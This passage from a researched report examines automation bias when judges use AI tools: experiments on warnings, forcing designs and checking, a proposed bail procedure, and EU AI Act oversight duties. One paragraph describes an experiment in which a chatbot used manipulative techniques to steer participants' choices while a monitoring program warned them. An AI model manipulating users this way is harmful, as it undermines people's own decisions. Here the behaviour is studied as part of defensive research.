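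Formal safeguards were patchy. About 20% of the judges prohibited AI use in their chambers, 24% had no official policy, and 45.5% said their court's administration had not offered training. The survey measured use, not reliance. A judge who uses a research tool every day may check its answers more carefully than one who uses it twice a year.

### The cost of refusing good advice

In *Silicon Formalism*, a GPT model received the materials from Klerman and Spamann's experiment with judges. It reached the legally correct outcome in 100% of cases, compared with 52% for the judges. This result suggests that, despite the invented citations, judges should not ignore these systems.

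If those judges had seen the model's answer, every override would have been a legal error. Their accuracy would have depended on how often they gave way when they disagreed with it:

*accuracy = 52% + (share of disagreements in which the judge gives way × 48%)*

In Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' experiment, lay participants switched to the program's prediction in 23% of disagreements. If the judges had switched at that rate, their accuracy would have risen only to about 63%. They would have relied on the system far too little, but they would not have shown automation bias, because they received no wrong advice.

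The comparison favors the model in some respects. The model and the judges were both given versions of a single dispute and the legal materials, so the model did not have to find precedents or sort through a messy file. The clerk's test memo shows how badly a tool can do when it has to supply the authorities itself. A decision also counted as correct only if it reached the outcome the law prescribed, and some judges may have understood the law but put fairness first.

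An imperfect assistant could still be worth following in cases like these. Suppose it is right in 90 of 100 cases, and judges working alone are right 52% of the time, both in the cases it gets right and in those it gets wrong. Judges would make 48 errors if they ignored the assistant and ten if they always followed it. About five of those ten would be in cases they would have decided correctly alone, but they would avoid about 43 other errors. An inquiry into mistakes made with AI, like the one that followed the two withdrawn rulings, could find the five new errors, but nobody would have a reason to investigate the 43 cases where following the assistant prevented an error.

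## Warnings compared with changes to the task

A court that wants judges to use good advice and catch bad advice can warn them about errors or change how they receive and check the advice. A warning takes very little effort and works with any software, but has had mixed results in experiments. Changes to the task have sometimes reduced over-reliance considerably, but they take time and can lead people to reject correct advice.

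### A hiring experiment with two messages

In the hiring study mentioned earlier, *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to act as human resources staff. An AI dashboard rated ten applicants for each of two jobs, and participants had up to ten minutes per job to choose the best five. The researchers planted three mistakes in each set of ratings. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one whose academic title it did not recognise. Participants could find the mistakes only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

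Everyone read a short description of the dashboard. One group also read that similar systems had made errors and that checking the ratings was essential. Another read that European data protection law required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain their reasoning afterwards.

| | Description only (28 people) | Warned about errors (33 people) | Told they were responsible (32 people) |
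|---|---|---|---|
| Detail pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detail pages opened, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Correct choices out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct choices out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Participants' rating of their own decisions, out of five | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

The warning about errors increased some kinds of checking. For the first job, the warned group opened significantly more detail pages than the group with only the description. For the second job, the significant increase was in transcripts of a chatbot's personality interviews, which could not reveal the planted mistakes. The warned group does not seem to have spent longer checking. For the first job, its published averages add up to about 231 seconds on applicants' pages and transcripts, compared with 310 for the group with only the description. For the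 second job, the totals were almost equal.

Neither message significantly improved the choices, but across all participants, those who opened more of the applicants' pages chose better (correlations of 0.34 to 0.49). This may be because conscientious people tend to check more and also choose well for other reasons. If so, making a less careful person open more pages would help less than the correlation suggests. The task also left little room for improvement, since every group averaged more than four correct choices out of five. With only about 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

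The warned group rated its own decisions significantly higher than the group given only the description did, although its decisions were no better. Two of the four questions in this self-rating asked whether participants had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the dashboard's ratings unchecked, so the higher rating may partly reflect the extra pages the warned group opened. Still, a warning could leave a judge feeling safer than the evidence justifies.

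Participants who read the message about responsibility agreed more strongly than the others that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible (3.50 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64 for the group given only the description). But the computer logs showed no significant increase in their checking. A court that sent judges a similar reminder and then surveyed them could easily conclude that it had increased checking even if it had not.

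### Making people accountable

Other experiments did more than remind people of a legal duty. In a 2000 flight-simulator study cited by Kupfer and colleagues, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made some participants responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Those participants checked the automated aid's output more and made fewer errors than participants without that responsibility.

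A later experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, gave 52 undergraduates a simulated combat task with an aid that was 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students held accountable. The result covers errors of all kinds, so it does not show whether accountability helped students resist wrong advice.

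Professionals may respond less to accountability than undergraduates do. Mosier and colleagues also varied accountability in their 1998 experiment with airline pilots and found no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to describe themselves that way. Judges are closer to these pilots than to undergraduates, because their job already makes them answerable. They give reasons that a higher court may read, so another reminder that they are accountable probably adds little.

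Kupfer and colleagues suggest that their message failed because accountability improves decisions only when people must answer for how they decide, not for the outcome. That distinction may be useful, but it only partly explains their result, because participants did expect questions about their reasoning. In a court, accountability for the process could mean recording which convictions the judge checked against the court file. Accountability for the outcome would mostly mean being blamed when a released defendant commits a crime, which gives a judge no reason to look for mistakes in a high-risk score.

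### Briefings, prompts and practice with failures

Skitka's experiment with one-person and two-person crews also tested instructions. The 144 students formed 48 pairs and 48 one-person crews and flew the same simulator as before, again with six missed events and six wrong directions.

| Instructions | Wrong directions followed, out of six | Share |
|---|---|---|
| You can check the aid's directions | 3.84 | 64% |
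| You must check every direction | 3.31 | 55% |
| People over-rely on such aids in these two ways; you must check every direction | 2.59 | 43% |

Only the third set of instructions, which explained omission and commission errors and how to prevent them, made a significant difference. It reduced commission errors by about a third. Half the crews also saw the word "Verify" next to each direction, which had no effect. A court would probably gain little by adding "please verify" to every AI summary.

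None of the measures reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. One likely reason is that a direction on the screen can remind people of the briefing, but when the aid misses an event, there is nothing on the screen to remind them. Similarly, a judge reading a summary that leaves out a witness's contradiction would see nothing to remind them of an earlier warning.

The second crew member may have failed to help because co-pilots had to work through 75 multiplication problems while they monitored the flight. A law clerk who reviews AI drafts between other assignments might add as little protection.

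The briefing helped students, but Mosier and others found no benefit from either the briefing or the prompts in a parallel study with airline crews, published in 2001. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The student experiment shows that a briefing can sometimes reduce it, though students who received the best instructions still followed more than two in five of the wrong directions.

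Letting people experience a system's failures may work better than describing them. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 engineering students on a spacecraft simulator like the one in Manzey's later study. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter made sure they knew.

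In the test that followed, the aid made nine correct diagnoses before it first missed a fault. Of the students who had only heard a warning about failures, 80% missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures. The second time the aid missed a fault, when both groups had experienced a failure, the rates were 22% and 18%.

The benefit did not extend to commission errors. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of students followed it, about equally in both groups. In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, students who saw wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not monitor the system more closely when the aid reported nothing. People apparently learn to distrust the function that has failed. The two results support each other, although the 2008 analysis included only 23 students and could have missed a smaller effect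 on commission errors.

This suggests that judges should practise on both kinds of mistake. An exercise with invented citations would prepare them to question what a draft contains, but it might not help them notice an argument the draft leaves out. JudgeGPT's training in Pakistan included practice in checking sources, but the trial did not measure whether judges caught more errors.

Kupfer and colleagues propose building deliberate errors into working systems and pointing them out when users overlook them. This would regularly remind users, through experience, that the system can fail. Courts would have to use closed cases for this, because a planted error that went unnoticed in a live case could put someone in jail.

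### The proposal for Uzbek judges

Uzbekistan adopted decrees in August 2025 that laid the legal basis for a "Digital Court" and an Academy of Justice. Gulyamov (2026), in *Превентивная психологическая подготовка судей к внедрению систем искусственного интеллекта* ("Preventive psychological preparation of judges for the implementation of AI systems"), proposes a course for judges at the new academy. It would first make them aware of automation bias, then teach them to evaluate AI recommendations critically, and finally establish lasting habits for working with the software. The model also covers motivation, in the form of professional autonomy, and managing anxiety.

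Gulyamov analysed Uzbek legislation, reviewed international research and developed the model from theories of decision-making and professional identity, but did not test the course on judges. The claim that the course would reduce automation bias is therefore a hypothesis, though the abstract's conclusions are worded more confidently.

The other experiments suggest that the first stage would achieve little on its own and that the effect of the second would depend on what judges practise. The academy could test this by teaching the course to randomly chosen groups first, then giving all the judges closed case files with planted errors, including some the software had failed to flag. Some files would also need to contain correct advice, because if the course made judges reject everything, they would score perfectly on the errors.

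### Deciding first, waiting and asking for advice

Designers can also add features, called cognitive forcing functions, that make it harder to accept advice without thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, traces them to medicine and aviation. Examples from those fields include checklists, pauses before a diagnosis and a rule that doctors must name an alternative diagnosis before accepting one.

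Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three of these designs with more common ones. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons, but in a quarter of cases it failed to recognise the right ingredient. In the common designs, the suggestion appeared immediately, sometimes with a statement of the AI's confidence. In the forcing designs, participants had to either answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

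The table shows how often people identified the right ingredient. The last row uses the measure of automation bias defined earlier, with people who answered the same questions without AI as the baseline.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |
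| Automation bias | – | 41 points | 22 points |

Forcing people to think cut the bias almost in half, but people without AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly.

The overall score was practically unchanged, which means that the forcing designs must have cost something on the other questions. The published figures imply that people answered about 72% of questions correctly when a correct suggestion appeared immediately and about 67% when a forcing design delayed it. Forcing therefore gained 19 points where the AI was wrong and lost about five where it was right. If *w* is the share of cases in which a system is wrong, the gain and the loss are equal when

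19 × *w* = 5 × (1 − *w*), so *w* = 5 ÷ 24 ≈ 21%.

By this estimate, a forcing design reduces the total number of errors only if the system is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. If the system were wrong in 5% of cases, the design would raise the overall error rate by nearly four percentage points. The five-point loss is imprecise because it depends on a small difference between rounded averages. People might also respond differently to a more reliable system. Still, a design that reduces automation bias can increase total errors. A court might accept that increase to avoid wrongful detentions caused by software.

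Participants rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex than the usual ones. They also trusted and liked the forcing designs slightly less, but not significantly so. Those who gave higher trust and preference ratings tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so judges' satisfaction with a tool is a poor reason for a court to buy it.

The time added depends on the design. A 30-second wait would add about 17 minutes to a day with 35 parole cases. Answering before seeing the recommendation takes longer if the judge would otherwise have relied on the system. In Swaroop and colleagues' experiment, people under time pressure who answered first took about a third longer per puzzle than those who saw the recommendation immediately, but they agreed with flawed recommendations less often.

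However, reaching a verdict before seeing the AI's rating does not reliably protect judges from automation bias. In a study by Agudo and colleagues, mock judges who decided first lost most of the advantage once they saw a wrong rating.

### Newer tests of forcing designs

Newer research has not consistently reproduced the benefit. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias in AI-assisted decisions.

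The study's own experiment had 150 participants talk to a chatbot that used manipulative techniques to steer their choices. Without any protection, they followed its recommendations 72% of the time. A second program that monitored the conversation and warned them when it detected manipulation reduced this to 54%. When participants also had to reply to the warning in writing, the rate was 63%, which did not differ significantly from either 72% or 54%. With briefings before the conversation, the rate was about 60%, which was not significantly different from the rate without protection.

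The written reply had no detectable benefit, although the experiment was too small to show that it did harm. The plain warning worked even though participants became no better at recognising manipulation. Across all groups, 80% of people never flagged a manipulative message.

Unlike Kupfer's and Skitka's warnings, this one appeared when it was needed and concerned a particular message. A comparable warning for a judge would read "the date of birth on this conviction does not match the defendant's", which is far more useful than "scores may contain errors". But it requires a second system that can find the mistake, and the monitoring program in *AI Watchdog* matched the researchers' own labels only about 80% of the time. Judges who got used to such warnings might also assume that everything was correct when none appeared, as the medical students seem to have done with prescribing alerts.

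It is also unclear how to apply forcing designs to drafted text. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that research on over-reliance has mostly used multiple-choice decisions with right and wrong answers. A judge can easily note "release" before opening a risk score, but writing a whole ruling before opening the AI's draft would defeat the purpose of the draft.

### Evidence, rival arguments and questions

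Another approach is to change what the system shows. A tool could present the relevant facts and leave the conclusion to the judge. Kupfer and colleagues tested a mild version by giving half their participants a single percentage for each applicant and the other half separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. People with the separate ratings spent longer on the front page (181 seconds compared with 106 for the first job), but they opened no more of the other pages and chose no better. Kupfer and colleagues still recommend less condensed displays, though their experiment gives little support for that. It was also a weak test of the approach, because the three ratings were still the system's conclusions rather than facts.

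The Tech Policy Press commentary *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* describes research on systems that gave people direct answers instead of supporting their own deliberation. These systems were associated with greater reliance over time, and when they later gave wrong guidance, people were worse at spotting even obvious errors. If the same happens in court, a tool that writes rulings could look successful for months while the judges who use it become less able to catch its mistakes.

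The most useful evidence to display is whatever makes the output easier to check. Maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues support this, since explanations reduced over-reliance only where they saved people work. In their review, Romeo and Conti similarly conclude that explanations are not enough and that getting people to verify the output is the most practical way to reduce the bias.

Another approach is to show users contrasting explanations that support different outcomes, as in Fregosi and Cabitza's "Judicial AI" design. They hope it will make people think harder, keep them feeling responsible and preserve their skills. Despite its name, the design is not specific to courts, and their two-group experiment involves classifying content. The study was still in progress when they reported it, so the benefits they describe are expected ones.

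Courts already have lawyers who argue for different outcomes, so the design would help most where a judge uses software privately. But if the system always produces two equally polished arguments, a weak case may look as strong as a good one. The judge would also have twice as much text to verify.

Jovchevski and colleagues propose two other kinds of friction. A "reflection machine" questions people about their decision so that they have to defend it. A "defeater" is a consideration that undermines the system's advice, such as a tool never having been validated for defendants like the one in the case. Both could address the strong form of automation bias, in which people know the contrary evidence and follow the system anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues argue philosophically and report no experiment of their own. The written replies in *AI Watchdog* give some reason for doubt, because people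 can answer a question by inventing a justification for what they already intended to do.

### Lighter caseloads and easier checks

If people defer to systems because they lack time and attention, a court might do better to reduce the demands on judges than to add steps. It could give them fewer cases, let them finish one task before starting another, or make each check easier. Some of these proposals have much more evidence than others.

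Of the changes to the task, making the system's advice easier to check has the best support, because Vasconcelos and colleagues directly varied how hard checking was, though they used mazes. Removing other tasks has less support. Parasuraman and Manzey link complacency to situations in which several tasks compete for attention, but interruptions did not increase automation bias among Lyell and colleagues' medical students. The benefit of lighter caseloads is inferred from experiments with time limits, which had mixed results. None of the experiments described here gave judges fewer cases and measured how they used the extra time.

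Several findings suggest that people with more time or attention to spare would not automatically use it for checking. The medical students who missed unsafe medicines reported less mental effort than those who caught them. In Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, people who had worked under time pressure kept up their pace after the pressure was removed. The students in Skitka's simulator did not track their target any better when an aid took over part of the monitoring.

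A simple formula shows why the use of spare time matters:

*errors caught = wrong outputs × share checked × share of checks that reveal the error*

Suppose a court holds 1,000 bail hearings and 50 of the risk scores are wrong. The judge checks 20% of the scores, and checking a wrong score reveals the error half the time, so the judge catches 50 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 5 errors. If the court reduces the judge's caseload but the judge still checks only 20% of the scores, the judge still catches five. If the judge uses the extra time to check every score, the judge catches 25. The judge misses the other 25 despite checking the record, and more time helps with those only if the judge uses it to check more carefully.

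Extra time could also reduce errors by giving the defence lawyer longer to explain what is wrong with the score. That would still be a form of checking, but the lawyer, rather than the judge, would look for the problems.

Making checks easier can also be much cheaper than reducing caseloads. For example, a judge might hear 30 bail cases in a five-hour day, at ten minutes each, and the court might want the judge to check every score without shortening the hearings.

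| Time to check a score | Hearings that fit into five hours | Extra judge time for the same caseload |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 30 | – |
| 1 minute | 27 | 10% |
| 5 minutes | 20 | 50% |

If a judge spends ten minutes on each case and checking the convictions in the score against a separate file adds five, the court needs 50% more judges to handle the same number of cases. If the screen shows each conviction next to the matching court record, and this cuts the check to one minute, the court needs only 10% more. These numbers are invented, but a court could time its own cases and checks before deciding whether to hire judges or redesign the screen.

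### A bail hearing with these changes

The changes might work together in a case like the earlier one, where a defendant's risk score includes a robbery conviction that belongs to someone with the same name. At present, the judge sees the score first and orders detention because the defence's proof of the mistake is near the back of the file.

In a revised procedure, the court withholds the score at first. The judge reads the charge, the defendant's record and the lawyers' submissions, then notes a provisional decision to release the defendant and the main facts behind it, which are two old theft convictions and no missed court dates. The court then shows the judge the score and a list of the facts used to calculate it, each linked to its source. The list includes a robbery that isn't in the judge's notes, so the judge knows to check it. The linked record gives a different date of birth from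 the defendant's, which suggests that the robbery conviction belongs to someone else.

The meal experiment supports the first step and the maze experiments support the second, but nobody has tested the combination on judges. The advantage may come mostly from the mismatch between the two lists, which gives judges one specific question to answer instead of a general duty to verify.

The judge then answers two short questions about which fact most strongly supports the decision and which counts most strongly against it. The court should ask both questions even when the judge follows the recommendation. If only overrides require reasons, a judge who is running late has an incentive to agree with the system because agreeing is quicker. The questions are the least certain part of the procedure, given the results for written replies, so a court short of time could drop them first.

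If the notes, the comparison and the questions take a minute each, a five-hour day has room for 23 hearings instead of 30. The procedure could also lead judges to reject correct scores. Suppose the score is right and the judge has overlooked a missed court date. The list of facts should reveal this, but a judge who has already written down "release" may be reluctant to change it, especially with the next case waiting. Cao and colleagues found that people tended to stick to their first answers. A trial of the procedure would therefore have to count how often judges rejected correct scores as well as how often they caught wrong ones.

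The procedure would also fail if the mistake were in the criminal record. The judge would read about the robbery before seeing the score, note it as a reason for detention and then see a score that also supported detention. Nothing on the screen would look wrong, so the defendant would depend on the judge reading the defence's filing.

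## The EU AI Act's duty to make overseers aware of automation bias

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation covering most uses of AI, requires makers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee those systems to remain aware of automation bias. This is a lighter measure than requiring courts to adopt something like the revised bail hearing, which a legislature could also do. Laux and Ruschemeier believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and automation bias is the only one it names. The duty does not yet apply to systems used in courts, because the EU postponed it in July 2026.

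### Which court systems are high-risk

The Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. The lawmakers' reasons include the risk of bias, error and opacity in systems that can affect the right to a fair trial (*Recital 61*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a web page from the EU's executive body, applies this definition to examples.

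| What the system does | High-risk? | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts a judgment from the file and case law | Yes | Helps interpret facts and apply law |
| Selects precedents by analysing the facts and suggests how they apply | Yes | Assists in the core judicial task |
| Searches published case law and summarises decisions | No, exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Improves the style of a judge's draft | No, exempt | Improves work the judge has completed |
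| Compares a judge's draft with the file and lists facts it leaves out | No, exempt | Improves work the judge has completed |
| Builds a chronology from the evidence | No, outside the definition | Organises material without evaluating it |
| Transcribes hearings | No, outside the definition | Technical recording only |

Examples like these are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge.

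The Commission mostly distinguishes systems by how close they come to the decision, not by how hard their output is to check. A tool that compiles a chronology from thousands of pages can leave out the one event that undermines a witness, and a judge could find the gap only by reading the pages. That is a typical omission error, but the duty to enable awareness of automation bias would not apply to the tool. Laux and Ruschemeier similarly observe that the Act's criteria for high risk do not include a design likely to produce automation bias.

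The exemption for tools that check a finished draft may have the useful side effect of encouraging makers to build software that judges use after they have worked through the file and reached a decision. A judge could still assume that nothing is missing from a draft because the tool flagged no omissions.

Simple risk scores may fall outside the Act. Laux and Ruschemeier think the credit score produced by the German agency SCHUFA is unlikely to meet the Act's definition of an AI system. If they are right, a European court that adopted a points-based score like the American PSA might not have to follow these rules either, even though most of the field evidence on judges concerns scores of that kind.

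Makers also decide for themselves, before selling a system, whether it qualifies for an exemption. One exemption covers software that isn't meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people can over-rely on software whose maker intended it only as support. They would let makers claim an exemption only after checking the system against the automation bias provision. Under the 2026 amendments, makers must still document their assessment and register the system. Authorities can ask to see the assessment, but nobody has to approve it in advance.

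### What the maker and the court must do

The Act divides responsibility between the "provider", usually the company that makes the system, and the "deployer", the organisation that uses it. When judges use a system, the deployer would usually be their court or the authority that runs the court. The judge oversees the system's output.

Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Paragraph 4(b), quoted here from the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the maker to enable overseers to "remain aware" that they may trust the system's output automatically or too much. This applies particularly to systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, which includes nearly all court software. Paragraph 4 also requires the maker to enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and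 disregard or override it.

Article 26(2), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, requires the court, as deployer, to choose overseers with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It does not mention automation bias.

Article 14 lets the maker either build a safeguard into the system or specify one for the deployer to carry out. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions for use, which can include such a safeguard. A company selling a risk-scoring system could therefore program it to hide the score until the judge had noted a provisional decision, or instruct the court to withhold the score until then. Unlike a notice about automation bias, either safeguard would change the order in which the judge sees the information.

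The Act permits such measures without clearly requiring them. Makers must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias only "as appropriate and proportionate", and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A court, as a deployer, could cite that freedom if a maker's instructions called for longer hearings.

The lawmakers did prescribe a procedure for one technology, remote biometric identification, which includes face recognition. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it. National or EU law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where applying it would be disproportionate. Two-person checks can fail, as Skitka's crews showed, but an inspector can at least establish whether two people carried them out. No comparable rule applies to judges who use a drafting tool.

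### The postponement to December 2027

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, moved the date for court systems to 2 December 2027 but left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged. The stated reasons were delays in writing technical standards and in setting up national authorities to enforce the rules.

Some courts will have longer. If a system is already on the market before December 2027, the rules apply only once its maker significantly changes the design, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. The date that counts is when the first unit of the system's type and model went on sale, so a court could buy a new copy of an old drafting tool in 2029 and use it for months before anyone had to enable its judges to remain aware of automation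 bias.

A weaker duty already applies. Since February 2025 the Act has required organisations that use AI to address their staff's "AI literacy", meaning their ability to use it competently. The 2026 regulation softened this duty too, so organisations must now take measures to support its development but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of literacy. A court could probably comply by offering a course, even if its judges became no better at catching errors.

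### Laux and Ruschemeier's objections

Laux and Ruschemeier point out that only the maker has an explicit duty concerning automation bias, although the bias occurs where people use the system. The maker controls the software, the screen and the instructions. The deployer, such as a court, controls workload, training, the working environment and how it holds people accountable. A maker can warn clearly against rushed decisions and still have no influence over a court that schedules 35 hearings a day.

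They try to close this gap with what they call a plausible reading of the two articles together. If the lawmakers thought automation bias important enough to name in the rules on oversight, the training and support that Article 26 requires should address it too. A court would then also have to enable its overseers to be aware of the bias, as far as the court controls the causes.

"Support" is the word in Article 26 most likely to cover caseloads, since a judge who has no time to open the evidence is poorly supported. But a court might not control its own caseload. Parliaments set budgets, prosecutors bring charges, and the law often fixes how soon a detained person must see a judge. Even a broad reading of Article 26 would not make parliaments or prosecutors responsible for automation bias.

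Laux and Ruschemeier also see a considerable risk that makers will treat the duty as only a duty to notify. A company might only add a sentence to the manual or a box for the judge to tick at login. The experiments on warnings suggest that such a notice would do little by itself.

But the two authors point out that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They conclude that a maker has not complied merely by supplying information, and that someone must assess whether it made people aware. They also argue that awareness is meant to reduce the bias, so evidence that the bias occurred could show that the maker or the court had failed in its duty. The argument from effectiveness is sound, but the last step depends on a generous interpretation. The lawmakers wrote "remain aware", and a company's lawyers would reply that a person can be fully aware of automation bias and still show it. Similarly,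 Mosier's pilots shut the engine down even though they knew the rule for confirming an engine fire.

Awareness is also hard to prove, because it is a state of mind and one bad decision rarely shows why a judge made it. Courts routinely infer states of mind such as criminal intent, but usually from an action that points to the intent. A judge who wrongly accepts a draft may have been unaware of automation bias, aware of it but tired, or persuaded by the draft. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that a standard psychological test will soon solve this problem. They note that researchers still dispute how well the Implicit Association Test, the best-known test of unconscious bias, predicts behaviour.

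The expert reviews they expect instead would draw on the technical documentation and logs that the Act requires. If a log shows that a judge approved a 30-page draft after 40 seconds, the judge almost certainly did not read it. Reviewers would find it much harder to detect automation bias in a judge who spent half an hour on the draft without registering the mistake, just as some of Manzey's students looked at their readings without registering what was wrong. Experts would also have no independent standard for deciding whether a judgment was correct.

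An experiment would give stronger evidence, but Laux and Ruschemeier consider re-enactments after the event too expensive. A rough calculation supports them for a single lawsuit. Suppose a maker claims that, when its software gives wrong advice, its safeguards cut judges' error rate from 45% to 35%. An 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level would require about 370 decisions in each of two groups. If each judge decided five closed cases with planted errors, the test would need about 150 judges, and more if some of them habitually deferred to the software. No defendant could organise that, but a company selling software to a national court system could do it once, before the launch.

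### When correction goes too far

Measures against automation bias can also teach people to reject good advice. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that Article 14 may encourage such rejection. A maker has an incentive to express doubts about its system's output to show that it has complied, while the deployer and the people affected bear the consequences when good advice is rejected.

Laux and Ruschemeier raise the possibility that makers could design systems to anticipate how users will correct them and adjust the output to keep the expected harm from errors low. If judges mentally subtracted ten percentage points from every risk score, a maker that knew this could display 40% for a defendant whose estimated risk is 30%. The average decision might improve, but a judge who took the score at face value would overestimate the risk, and the defence could not tell what the number meant. Laux and Ruschemeier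 note that such a design would go beyond what the Act requires. In a criminal court, it would also be hard to reconcile with the duty to enable judges to interpret the output correctly.

Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act's emphasis may reflect a deliberate choice by lawmakers to tolerate human errors as long as machines do not gain the power to decide. Many people would accept that choice for judges, but a defendant who stays in jail because a judge distrusted a correct low-risk score would have less reason to.

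The sole focus on over-reliance also fits poorly with the field evidence on judges. In Virginia and Dane County, judges often overrode simple risk scores, and a warning against trusting the scores too much could have led to more bad overrides. Such a warning would not address selective adherence either, since a judge who has just overridden a lenient score may feel properly sceptical. Laux and Ruschemeier would prefer a rule that covers every bias relevant to how people work with AI, including algorithm aversion.

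### Technical standards

Laux and Ruschemeier do not expect the EU to rewrite Article 14, so they turn to the technical standards that will specify how to comply with it. They propose that the standards refer to the current state of research on automation bias and, ideally, on human-AI interaction in general. Makers, and preferably deployers, would then have to keep up with the evidence. If new experiments showed that login warnings had no effect, a company could no longer rely on them.

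They describe testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias as a possible gold standard but doubt that the authorities would require such costly testing for every high-risk system. A cheaper option is a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. They concede that industry may capture the standard-setting process and that the research itself is uncertain. This uncertainty is a serious problem for courts because few of the experiments behind such a checklist tested judges.

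The content of these standards matters because it affects which systems are presumed to comply with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, explains that the Act presumes compliance if a system conforms to an officially published standard. A maker that only displayed a notice would start any dispute with that presumption in its favour if the standard accepted a notice as sufficient, but not if the standard required tests with users.

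In August 2026, the German standards body DIN published *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the English version of a draft European standard on human oversight, and took comments until 7 October. The draft has one clause on awareness of automation bias and one on testing for it, along with clauses on overload and on the measures that deployers carry out. Testing is the most promising of these for courts, provided it measures how often users accept wrong output and doesn't just ask whether they understood the manual. The two clauses on automation bias together take up no more than a page, which leaves little room for the differences between a judge, a border guard and a recruiter.

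The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

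### Easy checks, skilled users and good working conditions

In a 2024 article on automation bias in public administration, Ruschemeier and Hondrich argue that good working conditions or skilled users cannot substitute for outputs that are easy to check, or vice versa. This is a strong objection to any rule that lets the system's maker and the court each do only the part that suits them.

A defendant's risk score might include another man's robbery conviction. If the system's maker links each conviction to its court record, an experienced judge with two spare minutes can find the mistake. The same judge may need an hour with the file if there is no link, and won't open the record if there is no spare time. A new judge with both the link and the time may open the record but not think to compare the dates of birth, which is the only one of these problems that extra training would help with.

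Because the Act divides duties between the maker and the court, such failures are easy to overlook. The maker could show that its links worked and the court could show that its judges had attended a course, while nobody was responsible for finding out whether the judges had time to use the links. Article 14 would be more useful if it required makers to state how long a proper check takes. A court could then compare that time with the length of its hearings before buying the system.

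### The case for an awareness duty

A duty to enable awareness still has advantages. The Act covers recruitment, border control, education and courts, and a detailed rule that suited one area could do harm in another. Even within a court, having the judge decide before seeing the output suits a risk score better than a drafted ruling. Laux and Ruschemeier accept that the right measures depend on the case, and the mixed results for forcing designs are a good reason not to write one into law. Under a general duty, the measures can change as better evidence arrives.

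Awareness may also do more good among the people who buy and run these systems than among judges. While a judge can respond to automation bias by trying to be careful, a court administrator who knows about the problem can change the conditions in which judges decide, such as by asking the maker for linked sources, refusing a tool whose output takes too long to verify, or changing when the judge sees the score.

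Because of this duty, a defence lawyer could also ask what the system's maker told the court about over-reliance and whether the court followed that guidance. A judge criticised for overriding a recommendation could point out that, under the Act, judges are supposed to be able to do so.

These arguments support the duty as a minimum, but they do not show that a court has done enough once its judges have read a warning. They are strongest if the authorities adopt Laux and Ruschemeier's reading, in which "effective" oversight requires results.

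### Guidance written for judges

Judges' own institutions also give them guidance, which can be more specific than a law that covers all sectors. The 2025 guidance for judges in England and Wales reminds them that they are personally responsible for material issued in their name and should check the accuracy of anything an AI tool provides before relying on it. This guidance consists mostly of warnings, and it does not give judges more time or change what they see first.

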